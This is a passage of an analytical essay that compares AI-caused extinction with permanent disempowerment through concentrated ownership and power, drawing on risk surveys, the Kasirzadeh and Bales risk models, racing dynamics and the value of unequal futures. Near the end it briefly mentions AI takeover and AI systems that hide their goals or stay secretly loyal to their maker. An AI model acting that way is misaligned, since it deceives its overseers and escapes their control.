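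The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment and doesn't cover the causes of either. A researcher who feared killer robots and one who feared an all-powerful class of owners could both have answered 10 per cent. A smaller poll covers causes but not their probabilities. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 to name the main danger of the next ten years. The most common answer was malicious use, at 37.9 per cent. Another 28.2 per cent chose structural effects such as concentrated power, economic upheaval and weaker institutions, more than chose misaligned AI.

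Forecasts of the economic steps are much vaguer. Growiec and colleagues expect the labour share to fall "precipitously" once AI can do all essential work. They deliberately leave markets and people's preferences out of their model, so it doesn't produce a figure or a date. They also assume that ownership of each kind of asset stays as unequal as it is now. If ownership became more concentrated, inequality would rise further than in their model.

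The date of full automation is just as uncertain. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two answers should be much closer, since an occupation consists almost entirely of tasks. Any labour-share forecast based on these dates will carry over the 56-year gap between them.

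### One event or many

Ord described an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" at which humanity fails. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and distinguishes it from an accumulative view, in which AI causes many smaller harms that weaken institutions, markets and trust. None of these harms is existential alone, but they leave society vulnerable to a shock it would otherwise have survived, and that shock eventually causes an irreversible collapse.

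This view connects the concerns of two groups who often argue. In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton said that his fears about AI differed from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms that worry Gebru could lead to the outcome that worries Hinton. But accumulated harms have to pass some threshold before collapse becomes possible, and Kasirzadeh doesn't say where it lies. Unless we know the threshold, almost any social problem could count as a step towards the end of civilisation.

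The scenario only partly fits the accumulative view. Most people would gradually lose income, savings and bargaining power, but a collapse might never come. The economy could keep growing while most people had no say in it. There might still be a decisive moment, such as the day a government replaced its last human soldiers, though few people would recognise it at the time. In that case, Ord's description could fit the scenario better than it first seems to.

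In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) looks more closely at how harms combine. In his model, AI causes several distinct harms that make one another much worse and together cause an existential catastrophe or amount to one. These harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to weapons, lower wages and greater concentration of wealth.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the harms make one another worse. Suppose mass unemployment alone would create a 1 per cent chance of a major war, and disinformation alone another 1 per cent. If they didn't interact, both together would create a chance of about 2 per cent. If unemployed people were much easier to turn against a foreign enemy, the chance might be 6 per cent, and two-thirds of it would come from the interaction, which someone studying each harm separately would miss.

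Bales assumes that many people and institutions continue to share power, that change stays slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. Catastrophe in his model therefore doesn't require a superintelligent machine or a world dictator. He argues only that the scenario is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. Harms can also weaken one another. For instance, people who have lost their jobs to AI may trust it less and be harder for its makers to manipulate.

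### How the dangers affect one another

Economic hardship could make conflict more likely. The Nazi party won less than 3 per cent of the vote in Germany in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, when roughly three in ten workers had no job. Unemployment in the United States was almost as high, but Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt. Hardship is therefore dangerous mainly where institutions are already weak, and AI could cause hardship in many such countries at once.

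The hope of enormous profits may also make accidents more likely. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The teams all take full precautions if they don't mind who wins, but take fewer the more they dislike losing. A binding agreement to share the gains would make losing less painful, so a policy meant to reduce inequality could also make AI safer. It would help less in a race between governments that fear each other's armies.

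Concentration could reduce some other dangers. 80,000 Hours points out that a developer without competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety, and that fewer people could make a biological weapon if only one organisation had the necessary AI. A single world power would have no rival great power to fight, but the struggle to become that power could cause a war. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentration would increase or reduce the other dangers overall.

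A takeover by misaligned AI would make tax and ownership policy irrelevant, since the AI would have no reason to respect a pension fund's shares. But this isn't a strong reason to neglect such policies, because if the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, there is still a 90 per cent chance that people will have to decide who gets what. Success in controlling AI could even make distribution more urgent, because owners would have much less fear of AI turning on them if they used it to replace workers, soldiers and police.

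### Is a very unequal future as bad as extinction?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people would disagree, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and their descendants might live for millions of years. By this reasoning, a very unequal civilisation seems far better than extinction, since nearly everyone survives. But if the inequality is permanent, later generations won't have the freedom Parfit's survivors have to build any kind of society they like.

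How much this matters depends on what such a future would be worth. Let a good future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and call the value of a permanently unequal future *v*. A probability *p* of the unequal future is then as bad as an extinction risk of

*p* × (1 − *v*).

| What the unequal future is like | Value *v* | A 20% chance of it is as bad as an extinction risk of |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives well and the owners govern decently | 0.9 | 2% |
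| People live tolerably, but the owners waste most of what humanity could have achieved | 0.2 | 16% |
| A lasting tyranny in which most lives are miserable | −0.5 | 30% |

There are some good arguments for expecting the first kind of future, though 80,000 Hours, which lists them, doesn't find them very convincing. Even a small share of an enormous economy could make people richer than today's billionaires, if the owners allowed it. Dictators torture and censor partly because they fear losing power, and rulers who could never lose it would have less reason to do so. Decent people might also end up in charge.

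On the other side, secure rulers have no reason to keep their promises, and people who seize power are often cruel or selfish. Even kind rulers could make their own moral mistakes permanent. Educated Romans thought slavery was normal, and if they had been able to lock in their values forever, nobody could have abolished it. Some philosophers also think that political equality matters in itself, and that comfort cannot make up for losing it.

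The philosopher William MacAskill's 2025 *Better Futures* essays include an example that makes the quality of the future look even more important. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but a surviving civilisation achieves only 10 per cent of what it could, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large. This result depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. Someone who thinks a world of healthy, contented people already achieves most of what matters would use 90 per cent instead, and making survival certain would then be worth more than twice as much as perfecting the future.

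Andreas Schmidt and Daan Juijn avoid much of this dispute in *Economic Inequality and the Long-Term Future*. They conclude that people who care only about consequences, including those in the very distant future, have reason to reduce inequality, partly because it could make an existential catastrophe more likely, for example by weakening the institutions needed to prevent one. They admit that this link between inequality and catastrophe is speculative. If they are right, even someone who would give the unequal future a value of 0.9 should worry about the inequality that comes before it.

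### Which danger should come first?

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, partly because so few people work on it. Many officials, lawyers and academics deal with ordinary inequality and abuse of power, but the organisation knows of only a few dozen people working on the extreme form that AI could cause. As of September 2025, it knew of a single public grant programme, worth $4 million. There is also reason to start early, because votes and strikes are most useful before automation has gone far.

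Others think faster dangers deserve the attention. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, has said that AI may not leave the decades to respond that climate change did. If they are right, a catastrophe may come before a government that spends the next ten years designing a basic income can introduce it.

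Even 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover above power concentration, which it advises most people to keep in mind rather than work on directly. Clumsy efforts to prevent power concentration could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power or set off a scramble for it, and stricter government control of AI companies could help officials who want to seize power themselves.

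The argument for prioritizing faster dangers is strongest for work that only a few people can do. A researcher who can test whether an AI system hides its goals would probably waste that skill on tax law. But a tax lawyer can't do the researcher's job, so work on the two problems competes less for people than for money and politicians' time. Some measures help with both problems. Tests that could catch an AI system with its own goals could also catch one secretly loyal to its maker, and keeping humans in the police and army makes a country harder for either an AI system or a billionaire to take over.
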